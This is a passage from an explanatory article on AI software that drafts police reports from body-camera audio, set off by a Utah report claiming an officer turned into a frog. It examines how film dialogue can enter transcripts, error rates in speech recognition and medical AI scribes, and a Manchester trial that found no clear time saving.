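# The Utah police report that said an officer turned into a frog

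## Police reports and the software that drafts them

In December 2025 the Salt Lake City television station FOX 13 reported that software had drafted a police report saying an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. The software drafts reports from body camera recordings, and Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* was the first broadcast account, but the story spread widely only in January 2026. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), published on January 7, credits FOX 13 and dates the report to "last month". *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), from the Park Record, a local newspaper, attributes a very similar report to another Utah department.

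In an AI-drafted police report, software writes the first draft from a body-worn camera recording, and an officer then edits and signs it. The camera is a small device on the officer's uniform that records video and sound, including sound from any person, radio or television nearby. How much a mistake in the report matters depends on who reads it afterwards.

### What a police report is for

Most people who rely on a police report were not at the scene. The report is the official record of an arrest, a reported crime or a car crash, and generally the only written one, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge someone, insurance companies to work out who was liable for a crash, and investigators to examine misconduct allegations against officers. It is also a source for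 the crime statistics used in policy decisions.

Police reports have even more influence in lower-level criminal cases. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that decisions about pretrial detention, motions, plea bargains, sentencing and the revocation of probation can all rest on the report.

Officers also routinely reread their own reports before they testify, which can be months or years after the arrest. *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (Fedore, 2026) quotes an example from Keith Nachbar, a criminal defense lawyer in Casper, Wyoming. After six months, an officer may no longer remember whether a suspect reached toward his waistband or into it, so he checks the report. If the report is wrong, he may testify to the wrong version and believe it.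 An officer who writes his own report has at least had to reconstruct the scene from memory first, Nachbar said, a step that an officer who starts from a draft can skip.

A false sentence in a police report should be exposed at trial, where the defense lawyer can question the officer under oath and play the recording. But according to Ferguson, more than 95% of American criminal cases are resolved by plea bargaining. The defendant pleads guilty, usually in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence, and the case ends without anyone cross-examining the officer. Most cases are misdemeanors, the less serious class of crimes. *Cops are using AI to write reports*, an Associated Press story by Murphy and O'Brien (2024), reports Ferguson's point that in misdemeanor cases the police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees.

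Defense lawyers can still watch the footage before a client pleads. The head of Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers told the Park Record that AI drafts would require them to do so in more and more cases, which could burden overworked public defenders most. A reader would notice a frog in a report but would probably miss a wrong name or a mistake about where someone's hand was, and after a plea there may be no later chance to catch the error.

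### How drafting software arrived

Police had body-camera recordings before they had software to draft their reports. *Local Police Departments, 2013* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2015) estimated that 32% of local police departments gave body cameras to at least some officers in 2013. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2018) reported that 47% of state and local agencies had acquired them by 2016. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) gives 62% for 2020 and found that 91.6% of the 699 agencies that answered its 2025 survey had cameras. Only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those with cameras may have been more likely to reply, so the true share may well be lower.

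Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American market for body cameras, already stored the recordings of customers who used its evidence service. On April 23, 2024, it announced Draft One, which drafts a report's narrative from a camera's audio (Axon, 2024). The company said a draft would be ready within five minutes of the end of an incident. Murphy and O'Brien reported that Draft One runs on the same OpenAI technology as ChatGPT. Axon had also tried having software describe the video, but set that aside after some results that its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, described as insensitive.

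Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into a written transcript. Speaker separation, which engineers call diarization, identifies which stretches of a recording belong to which voice. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer then corrects the text and fills in the bracketed gaps that the software leaves for missing details, as the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) explained in a newsletter. Finally, the officer signs the report. In KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, a California officer reads out the statement she has to accept in Draft One, that the report accurately represents her own recollection of events and that she is willing to testify to it.

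Some departments also have the software insert obvious mistakes, called seeded errors, which the officer must find and remove before continuing. The software's audit log records who used it, when and on which recording.

Two terms describe mistakes that nobody inserted on purpose. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the input doesn't support. Misattributed speech is speech on the recording that the software credits to the wrong speaker or wrongly treats as part of the event.

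Police departments tried Draft One that same year, with different rules about which cases it could be used for. Oklahoma City's department, which had 1,170 officers, limited it to minor incidents that involved no arrests, felonies or violent crimes, after local prosecutors advised caution. After one of its sergeants spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with his dog, the software drafted his report in eight seconds. Typing it himself would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes. In Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, officers could use it on any kind of case. Boulder, Colorado, began with minor incidents in January 2024, before the public launch. Its police chief told the COPS Office that the department then allowed it for all cases, and that officers had used it on a violent domestic case and a sexual assault. By the autumn, KQED had identified five California departments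 that were using or testing it, including East Palo Alto and Fresno. Axon's competitors included Truleo and Policereports.ai.

Code Four followed in 2025. George Cheng and Dylan Nguyen began building it that April as students at MIT, according to Fedore, and dropped out to run the company. Both were 19 when FOX 13 reported on them. Code Four's launch notice names a third founder, Natnael Kahssay. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator helped the company get its first funding, according to StateScoop's *Police AI platform uses ‘Easter eggs’ to verify human review*. The product uses video as well as sound and costs much less than Draft One. It inserts odd words such as "axolotl" as deliberate errors, which Cheng calls Easter eggs. Heber City was trying out both products when the frog story broke.

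### What the companies claim

Companies that sell report-writing software argue that officers spend too much time writing and that software can save much of that time. Axon and Code Four both say writing takes up to 40% of an officer's time, which Axon equates to 15 hours a week. Code Four also says officers write three to five reports a shift, at 45 to 90 minutes each. That adds up to between 2.25 and 7.5 hours, and the upper figure is nearly all of an eight-hour shift.

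These are company claims, and "up to" means the 40% is a maximum, not an average. But many officers do spend a lot of time on reports. In a survey that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on them and 14% spent more than four.

Estimates of the time saved vary. Axon says on its product page that the software could cut report-writing time in half. In its launch announcement, the company cited trials at police agencies that saved roughly an hour a day per officer, enough to give eight officers an extra eight-hour shift between them. It also quoted a Fort Collins sergeant whose department had seen an 82% drop in writing time.

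The estimates of time saved are hard to reconcile. An officer who spends 15 hours a week on reports, the upper figure, averages three hours a day over a five-day week, so saving an hour a day would cut that time by a third. KQED gave average report times for Fort Collins of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a drop of about 65%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, the first independent trial, published in October 2024, found no meaningful saving.

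Axon also promotes the quality of the drafts. It ran a double-blind comparison in which 24 outside experts, including district attorneys and police commanders, judged reports written with and without Draft One. Axon says the Draft One reports did as well or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence.

Many police chiefs have reason to listen because they cannot fill their vacancies. East Palo Alto had a budget for 36 officers in 2024 and was eight short. Smith told shareholders that August that many departments were 15 to 20% below their target numbers, and that for them, freeing 20 to 25% of an officer's day would be almost like adding a fifth to the force overnight. He has since told investors that at least half of a police department's workload can probably be automated. Aaron Cross, a sergeant who heads the sheriff's deputies' union in Pima County, Arizona,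 said of that claim to Proof News, "I think it's absurd." His union had helped defeat a ten-year, $45 million AI contract there.

### How widely departments use it

There seems to be no independent national count of the departments that use software to draft reports, and the large published figures measure other things. Proof News reported in 2026 that Axon had contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies, but those contracts cover Tasers and cameras as well as software. Axon's "AI Era" plan, a bundle that includes report drafting, accounted for $750 million of the company's $7.4 billion in bookings for 2025, according to Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company*. A department that has bought the AI features may not be using them. Police in Kennewick, Washington, had yet to switch theirs on because they first wanted to decide whether software should draft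 reports of arrests or only of incidents such as thefts.

Axon told Proof News that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 incident reports in its first year, or 22 minutes a report. If that is the full count of reports, it is small: a hundred officers working 250 shifts each would write as many at four reports a shift, the middle of Code Four's range.

StateScoop reported in 2026 that Code Four had nearly 140 agencies as customers. In August of that year, Cheng told Fedore that it had about 165, which mostly used it for investigations and report writing. That is under 1% of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States. Cheng expects all of them to adopt some form of AI within two to three years.

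Local reporting from 2026 suggests that many police departments are trying AI report-writing software but fewer have settled on it. In January, Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) described pilots from California to Hawaii, with San Francisco using Draft One for citations and lower-level cases. In August, three Wyoming departments were testing some kind of AI tool. In September, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found "a small but growing number" of departments in Michigan using AI for reports. A month later, the Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported that departments there were still considering it and that Axon still claimed to halve the writing time. Draft One is the most popular product, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is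 sharply critical of it.

None of these figures includes officers who use a public chatbot on their own initiative. The Federation of American Scientists warns that some already do, and that free services may expose what an officer types into them. Cheng, who sells an alternative, told StateScoop that "your officers are probably using ChatGPT."

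## How film dialogue can become an event in a report

No recording, transcript or draft from the frog incident has become public, so any account of the cause is an inference from the police explanation and from how the software works. Police blamed the film playing in the background. That is plausible because drafting software works mainly from words, and each processing step discards some of the evidence about where those words came from.

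### From the room to the transcript

A microphone measures changes in air pressure, so it records the sum of a resident's voice and an actor's voice from a television. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025), a paper on smart speakers, models played-back speech in two steps. The loudspeaker turns an original signal x into a sound s = h_dev · x, where h_dev is the device's effect on each frequency. The air between the loudspeaker and the microphone then changes the sound again, so the microphone receives y = h_air · s. Played-back speech therefore carries a trace of the loudspeaker that live speech lacks, even when the words are the same.

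The camera's position also affects how clearly it records each voice. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) used 1,225 videos, totaling almost 1,900 hours, from the police department in Rochester, New York, and found that the officer's voice was often the clearest, probably because the microphone is so close to it. A resident across the room lacks this advantage, so her voice may be no clearer on the recording than her television.

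When the officer stops recording, Axon's system uploads the audio and transcribes it. Axon (2026) tells users that its transcription software averages 80% accuracy on public safety recordings, or about one wrong word in five, and reaches the high 90s when the audio is clear. The transcript also leaves out the echo, loudness and tinny quality from which a listener could tell that a voice was coming from a television.

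Some speech systems first run a detector that discards audio without speech, but this doesn't filter out film dialogue. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (2022) describes a detector that worked well in real homes at removing footsteps and music without lyrics. It let television through whenever actors or newsreaders were talking, because that is human speech.

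Next, Axon's software separates the speakers by starting a new line wherever it detects a change of speaker. Axon warns that these assignments may be wrong. The speaker labels are hidden by default, so an officer who opens the transcript sees where the speaker changes but not which speaker is talking, unless he turns the labels on. Even a correct label such as "Speaker 3" only distinguishes that voice from the others and doesn't show whether the speaker was in the room.

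### From the transcript to the draft

The officer now gives the software some context. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), he picks one or more recordings, then enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether he made an arrest. He chooses a length of around 200 words, 300 to 500 words or 600 to 800 words, and can add details by speaking or typing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that the software writes the report from his selections and the recording.

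The language model also receives instructions that the officer doesn't write. Noah Spitzer-Williams, the product manager for Draft One, said in Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) that the company feeds in the transcript and instructions for turning it into a police narrative. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes an Axon executive who called these instructions a "law enforcement layer". They cover what a good report looks like, what to include or leave out, and when to ask the officer for more. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the public cannot read the instructions, although small changes in wording can change the output a lot.

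These instructions can make a stray line of dialogue look relevant. If the officer has selected "Domestic Dispute", an angry sentence from a film fits the type of report the model is generating. Draft One also writes in the first person by default ("I did this"), with the officer as "I". When one film character says "you" to another, the model may therefore treat the officer as the person addressed. This is one way a report could say that an officer turned into a frog, though nobody has shown that the Utah error happened this way.

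The gaps in the draft also come from these instructions. According to Axon's *Resource Center*, the company tells the model to write [INSERT] wherever the report seems to need a detail that the model doesn't have. This discourages guessing, but it doesn't keep out a line of film dialogue, which adds a detail where none was missing.

Axon also reminds officers that they must add what they saw, because a draft can include only what was said aloud. The opposite problem, that cameras also pick up plenty of speech unrelated to the incident, gets less attention. An Oklahoma City detective told the COPS Office, "Everything the AI–generated report says was heard; it's not creating evidence." The frog sentence may well meet that standard, since something about a frog probably was audible, but the report was still false.

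Only the officer can supply the missing context, because he knows that a television was on. Axon's system can show him the recording and the transcript next to the draft. But a department can also let some users draft from transcripts without being able to play the recordings, so they have to rely on memory. Axon blocks playback by default when a department creates a new role.

### An invented example

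In this invented exchange, an officer is talking to a resident about her neighbor while a cartoon plays on her television. The last two columns show the labels the software might assign, first if it separates all three voices and then if it confuses the television with the resident.

| Time | Actual source | Words | Three voices separated | Television confused with resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
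| 0:04 | Officer | Evening, ma'am. You called about your neighbor? | Speaker 1 | Speaker 1 |
| 0:07 | Resident | He was banging on my door again. | Speaker 2 | Speaker 2 |
| 0:10 | Television | Look at you! You've turned into a frog! | Speaker 3 | Speaker 2 |
| 0:13 | Officer | Did he say anything to you? | Speaker 1 | Speaker 1 |
| 0:15 | Television | He said he'd kill me. | Speaker 3 | Speaker 2 |
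| 0:18 | Resident | Then he left. | Speaker 2 | Speaker 2 |
| 0:20 | Officer | Are you hurt? | Speaker 1 | Speaker 1 |
| 0:21 | Resident | No. I just want it to stop. | Speaker 2 | Speaker 2 |

At 0:15 the resident shakes her head. That is her answer to the officer's question, and it makes no sound. Without speaker labels, the transcript might read:

> Evening ma'am you called about your neighbor he was banging on my door again look at you you've turned into a frog did he say anything to you he said he'd kill me then he left are you hurt no I just want it to stop

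A language model could turn that into this narrative:

> I spoke with a resident who said her neighbor had been banging on her door again. During the conversation, I turned into a frog. She said the neighbor had said he would kill her and then left. She was not injured.

If the speaker labels confused the television with the resident, the report would be much the same, though it might say the resident told the officer that he had turned into a frog. The threat would look even better supported, because the label would attribute it to her.

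Perfect separation of the voices doesn't solve the problem either:

> The resident said her neighbor had been banging on her door and then left. A second person in the home said the neighbor had threatened to kill them.

The software has separated every voice correctly and the report has gained a witness who doesn't exist. To leave the cartoon out reliably, the model would need to know that Speaker 3 was a television:

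> The resident said her neighbor had been banging on her door again and then left. She was not injured and said she wanted it to stop.

Even this version lacks her answer about what the neighbor said, because she nodded or shook her head instead of speaking, so the officer would have to add it himself.

### Hallucination or misattributed speech?

In the invented example, every word that caused the mistake is in the recording. The mistake is about who said the words and whether they were part of the event, so it is misattributed speech rather than a hallucination, which would have no source in the recording.

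*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a clear hallucination by a prototype that writes witness statements. The draft described someone as "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her during the interview. A project at Carnegie Mellon University found a subtler hallucination, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The input for an assault report indicated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the software wrote that the victim had refused to go.

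The frog sentence most resembles misattributed speech. The police said that a film about people who turn into frogs was playing, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the model had invented the same transformation. A character may have said something very close to the sentence, or the model may have taken the frog from the film and added the officer. Only the transcript could show which happened.

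The distinction affects which safeguards are useful. Spitzer-Williams told Police Magazine that Axon had turned the model's "creativity" down to zero, presumably meaning the setting that engineers call temperature. A language model builds text piece by piece, and the temperature controls how often it picks a less probable piece. Fortune (2024) reported that Spitzer-Williams also said turning the creativity down keeps the model from embellishing in the way ChatGPT might. This is a reasonable defense against some hallucinations, but a model that follows a transcript closely will also reproduce events from the film dialogue in it.

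### When speech recognition invents text

Speech recognition can also hallucinate, before a language model starts writing the report. Most of the public evidence is about Whisper, an open model from OpenAI. This section uses Whisper as a stand-in because Axon doesn't name its own speech recognition model, describing it only as the best available for public safety recordings.

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Zolkepli explains that part of Whisper works like a language model, so when the audio provides little information, it generates fluent text, as it was trained to do.

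These figures describe the model on its own, tested on difficult audio. Many products put a speech detector in front of it or filter its output afterwards. Results also depend heavily on the test sounds and on what counts as an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 40.3% of non-speech inputs produced text. The best-known estimate for recordings of real speech is far lower. It comes from a 2024 test, cited by Zolkepli, on more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence.

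Whisper-style invention seems unlikely to explain the frog, even though the film is a musical. Invented phrases tend to be stock ones, such as "Thank you for watching." Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that a limited set of them recurs so often that a list of known phrases can filter many of them out. A sentence that matches the plot of the film in the room is much better explained by real dialogue.

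Film dialogue differs from silence or music because the words are actually spoken, so a transcript that includes them is correct. A better speech recognizer would capture the dialogue more accurately, which could make the report worse.

### When voices overlap

Speaker separation is weakest in conditions that police often meet. Srbinovska and colleagues found that their separation model worked well on the Rochester recordings when there were two speakers, but struggled with rapid interruptions or three or more overlapping voices. A television playing while an officer and a resident talk can produce three. In recordings longer than about half an hour, the software often began to confuse or swap speakers later on. In a check of 20 transcripts, even the better of two Whisper models produced an average of 458.5 repeated lines per transcript. The researchers concluded that they needed people to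 verify and correct the transcripts.

That study used open software, and commercial products may do better. But Draft One customers have reported similar trouble. They told the trade publication IPVM, which Stanley cites, that the product did worse in noisy places and when unrelated conversation, such as radio chatter, interrupted.

The problem dates back to at least 2017, when *Automatic Conflict Detection in Police Body-Worn Audio* used 105 recordings from the Los Angeles police. The best separation methods of the time had average error rates of at least 18% on fairly clean material such as broadcast meetings, and did much worse on the police audio.

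*The Multimodal Information based Speech Processing (MISP) 2022 Challenge* (2023) describes a competition to transcribe conversations in rooms where a television was on. In one example, loud actors on the television drowned out the person the software was supposed to transcribe. In another, the background sound led the software to assign one person's speech to someone else. So a film can replace a person's answer with a line of its own in the transcript, or cause the software to credit real speech to the wrong person.

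### What studies of medical notes add

Doctors have used comparable software on a large scale. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and approves. Some research on these tools counts misattributed speech separately from hallucination.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for errors. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the checked notes. Another 9.3% had "accidental inclusions", which are things someone really said during the visit but the software included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. Omissions were the most common error, at 18%.

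One of the accidental inclusions closely resembles the invented police example. The note listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A doctor who didn't remember the conversation would have no reason to doubt the entry. Physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 5.3% of the notes contained one that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, misattribution was nearly as common as hallucination, even though medical visits are usually much quieter than police calls.

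Other studies report hallucination rates that look far lower. *Beyond human ears* puts the low estimates at around 1 to 3% and notes that researchers define the term differently. Studies also count different units. The largest manual evaluation, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes, covered 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Of those hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence does not conflict with a rate of 11.5% per note.

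An AI scribe can repeat a mistake that was already in the conversation it summarizes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. The first scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the second repeated 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10, but they repeated only 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's words. Each scribe repeated only one of the four errors in which the interpreter had added words, though four cases are too few to show much.

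A summary can filter out some earlier mistakes, but there is little reason to rely on it to do so. The results for patients are the most worrying for police reports, because these also depend on what other people told the writer. The model would receive the invented death threat as a statement by the resident.

Switching to another product may reduce the errors but not eliminate them. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care, and none was consistently error-free.

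### Would a picture of the television have helped?

Heber City was trying out two products, and only Code Four's uses video. Video could help by showing the television, or by showing that the resident's lips were not moving while "she" reported a death threat. In the invented example, it could also have shown her shaking her head.

The best direct comparison of video with sound alone comes from medicine. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, used camera glasses to record pharmacists in 100 simulated interviews about patients' medication. The same AI model was 98% accurate when given the full video and 81% accurate when given only the sound.

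Almost all of that gain came from details that the audio version had missed. Omissions fell from 358 to 10, while wrong entries fell only from 52 to 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The interviews also favored video because the camera could see the medicine packages. A frog sentence is a wrong entry, so this study is only weak evidence that a camera would have prevented it.

Research on voice assistants is more encouraging. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) tested software that decides whether a person is talking to a device or to someone else. Adding a camera raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed speech and false alarms, from 0.86 to 0.95. The gain was largest with four speakers and a lot of noise. However, these were a company's internal tests of a different task, and people who talk to a device often face it. A body camera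 points the same way as the officer's chest, so it may not see a television that is behind him or in the next room.

Code Four says its product combines searchable text with key frames, which are selected still images. These frames would help the software recognize film dialogue only if one showed the television and the software connected it to the voice on the soundtrack. Even systems that combine sound and pictures made mistakes with television noise in the 2022 competition.

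Video could also create new errors. A model that describes footage might report a fight in a film as a real fight in the room. The Federation of American Scientists warns that turning video into accurate text can be even harder than transcribing speech. If Code Four's product wrote the frog sentence, it made the error despite having access to video, whereas Draft One would have had no video to use.

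### Possible remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy would be to detect and label speech that comes from a loudspeaker. Researchers have worked on this for years to stop attackers from fooling voice assistants with recordings. But according to *MagLive* (2024), existing methods for smart speakers rely on several microphones, special sensors or an extra device that the user wears, and a police department cannot add those to a recording it already has.

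Several microphones help because they let software work out where a sound comes from. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, removing that ability lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.74 when a television was on, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 when there was no competing sound. Even in the complete system, television raised the rate of false triggers, in which the software wrongly accepts speech not meant for it, from 2.1% to 7.8%. A stricter threshold lowered that rate to 3.4%, but the system then missed about another 6% of the speech it was supposed to accept.

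Police would face a similar trade-off, with more at stake. A filter that deletes doubtful speech might delete a victim who is speaking quietly next to a loud television. Zolkepli found an extreme case in a variant of Whisper that had learned to stay silent over noise. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people really spoke, compared with 69.8%. Zolkepli then trained models on both non-speech sounds and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of them invented less than large-v3 and recovered more real phrases, so the trade-off is not fixed. That training still wouldn't teach a model to ignore film dialogue, which is real speech.

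A voice from a loudspeaker may be the most important evidence in a case, such as a threat left on voicemail or a suspect on speakerphone. Labeling such speech would be safer than deleting it, but software would still have to determine what belongs to the incident. *Measurement Method Options to Investigate Digital Screen Technology Use by Children*, a review of research methods, notes that software has become better at distinguishing people's speech from screen speech. It generally cannot detect whether a television is in the foreground or the background.

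Matching the wearer's voice is easier. The 2017 study of Los Angeles recordings proposed that each officer record a few minutes of clean speech once in their career, so that software could recognize their voice. *Deep learning-based automated speech detection as a marker of social functioning* describes a model that separated the speech of people wearing a recorder from that of other people nearby. Identifying the wearer could keep a report from attributing an actor's words to the officer, but it would not distinguish the resident from the television, because it would only show that neither voice was the officer's.

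A language model could also try to identify film dialogue from the text alone. In the invented example, it would probably recognize the line about the frog but might miss the threat. According to *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, using a general model to correct speaker labels can add errors unless developers have trained it for that task.

Linking each sentence of a draft to a timestamp is more practical. Axon already synchronizes its transcripts with the recording, so that clicking on a word plays that moment. Carahsoft's *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, a distributor's product page, describes Code Four's drafts as "source-linked". Such a link would expose a pure hallucination, because the recording would contain no matching words, but it would not by itself expose a misattributed line, because those words are in the recording. The officer would need to click on the link,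 listen, and recognize that the voice came from a television. That takes time, which the software is supposed to save, and the officer must have permission to play the recording.

Checking whether the text seems plausible is the weakest protection against film dialogue. Axon has an internal tool that scores transcripts higher when they sound natural and human, though the company uses it to evaluate its products, not to correct reports. A screenwriter's dialogue would presumably score very well. A check on the draft's meaning would be more likely to catch the frog, but it could also flag accurate reports, because people in a mental health crisis sometimes tell officers that they have turned into something else, and the report should record that.

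Officers can also address the problem without new software by asking the resident to turn the television off or saying aloud that a film is playing. Axon already encourages officers to narrate what is happening while they record. Either step works when the officer notices the television and has time to think about it, which won't be true of every call.

### Why the plausible mistake is more dangerous

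A reader can reject the frog sentence without knowing anything about the case. "The neighbor had said he would kill her" is plausible, because neighbors do make threats and nothing in the sentence suggests that it came from a cartoon. To find the mistake, the reader must remember the conversation accurately or compare the draft with the recording.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that a different film in Utah might have produced a far more dangerous error than the frog. In the Carnegie Mellon project, experienced officers missed many of the mistakes in prewritten reports they were asked to correct. One report wrongly had a suspect holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better on their own cases. Some public defenders described a similar difficulty with AI tools in *How Can AI Augment Access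 to Justice?* (2025), saying that misleading summaries were harder to spot than obvious mistakes in citations.

A plausible line from background audio may also help the officer. Stanley warns that software could pick up something on the recording that the officer never heard, and that the officer could then use it to justify a search or an arrest after the fact. An officer has less reason to question such a line than one that says he turned into a frog, because it supports what he did.

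In the invented report, both false sentences came from the same television within five seconds of each other. If an officer deletes only the frog sentence, which nobody would have believed, the signed report still contains an accusation that the resident never made. The frog sentence is a useful warning that the television got into the transcript and that the officer needs to check the rest of the draft against the recording.

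## What trials and critics had found before Heber City

Police departments buy the software to save time, but comparing a draft with the recording takes time. Between April 2024 and the autumn of 2025, researchers and several departments tried to measure how much time the software saved after officers had corrected its drafts. Civil liberties groups asked what would happen to the evidence if officers didn't correct them.

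### A randomized trial in New Hampshire

The best evidence on speed comes from a randomized controlled trial of Draft One in the patrol division of Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology* that October. The researchers randomly assigned 42 officers to use the software, while 43 others wrote reports as usual. They registered their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, which kept them from choosing a method to suit the result. Matt Barter worked for the Manchester department, and the study had no outside funding.

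The officers in the Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video at roll call in May 2024. They were instructed to open each report in the department's records system before generating a draft, because the researchers used that system to time the reports. Timing started when an officer opened a new report and stopped when the officer sent it for review, so it included the narrative, corrections, data entry and any interruptions.

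The main analysis fitted this equation to 755 reports:

minutes<sub>ij</sub> = γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub> · AI<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here i is a report and j is the officer who wrote it. AI<sub>j</sub> is 1 for officers with Draft One and 0 for the rest, u<sub>j</sub> accounts for differences in officers' writing speed, and e<sub>ij</sub> is everything else that affected how long a report took. γ<sub>1</sub> is the software's average effect in minutes.

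The estimated saving was 30 minutes a report, but the standard error was 40 minutes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. A few reports stayed open for so long that they dominated the data. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, based on the department's past reports, but the unexplained variation in the trial was 519 minutes.

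The additional analyses are more informative because they limit the influence of those few reports. Without the 23 reports that took four hours or more, the control group averaged 51 minutes and the Draft One group was two minutes slower, with an interval from about six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. On a logarithmic scale, which keeps all 755 reports but gives the longest less weight, the difference was about 2%, give or take 20%. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year, before and after the software arrived, also found no significant effect. Even the favorable ends of these ranges fall far short of the 82% in Axon's launch announcement.

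Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many officers already use templates for common calls, and filling in a template may be much like filling in the gaps in a draft. Draft One also writes only the narrative, while reports require a lot of data entry, with a separate record for each witness, suspect and item of property.

Data entry can't be the whole explanation. It takes the same time with or without the software, so it lowers the percentage saved but not the number of minutes. If Draft One had saved Manchester's officers 15 minutes a report, as the Fort Collins averages suggest, the trial should have detected it. Manchester's officers may already have been writing their narratives quickly, or the Fort Collins officers may have used the software mostly on simple calls, which would make it seem to save more time than it did.

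The trial was limited to officers who had agreed to take part, and Axon told the researchers that the product was then running on a "mini" version of GPT-4. The paper does not report how many of the Draft One group's reports began as AI drafts. If officers often skipped the software, the trial would understate its effect. Ian Adams, who led the study, urged caution in an interview with KQED because the trial had measured one outcome in one department over a short period.

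The Manchester trial also can't settle whether Draft One is worth the money. East Palo Alto's contract costs about $70 per camera per month, or $840 a year. If an officer's time costs $60 an hour, the software has to save 14 hours a year to pay for itself, which is under three minutes on each of 300 reports. The trial was too imprecise to detect a saving that small, so it is weak evidence about whether the software saves any time. It is still strong evidence against the claim that the software halves the time a report takes.

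### Officers who felt faster

Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the patrol officers and their supervisors after the trial (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). Most officers liked the idea of AI-assisted reports. Of those who had used the software, 48% said it saved them time. But users didn't rate its usefulness, speed or effect on quality significantly differently from officers who had never been given it.

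Nearly half the users said they saved time, but the records system showed no detectable saving. Some may have been right, if others lost as much time as they gained. The work may also have become easier without becoming shorter. Wendy Venegas, an East Palo Alto officer, told KQED that the drafts help her overcome writer's block after a long day on patrol. That is a benefit, but it doesn't put more officers on the street. The gap between reported and recorded savings also makes some departments' own figures hard to interpret. Police in Campbell, California, said the software saved about 50 hours in its first month, a total based on officers' own accounts.

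The supervisors noticed better, more complete reports and more efficient writing. If they send fewer reports back for revision, a department could save time that the Manchester trial would not have measured, because its timing stopped at submission. But these were only impressions, and a supervisor can judge whether a report is clear without knowing whether it is true.

Axon's own quality study has the same weakness. Axon (2024) gave its 24 reviewers 120 narratives of 150 to 1,200 words, half written by officers alone and half drafted by the software and then edited. It promotes the results for qualities such as neutrality and coherence, but not for accuracy. A sentence like "The neighbor had said he would kill her" is neutral and coherent even if it is false. Outside researchers first published a blind comparison that included accuracy in 2026.

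### Why Anchorage stopped

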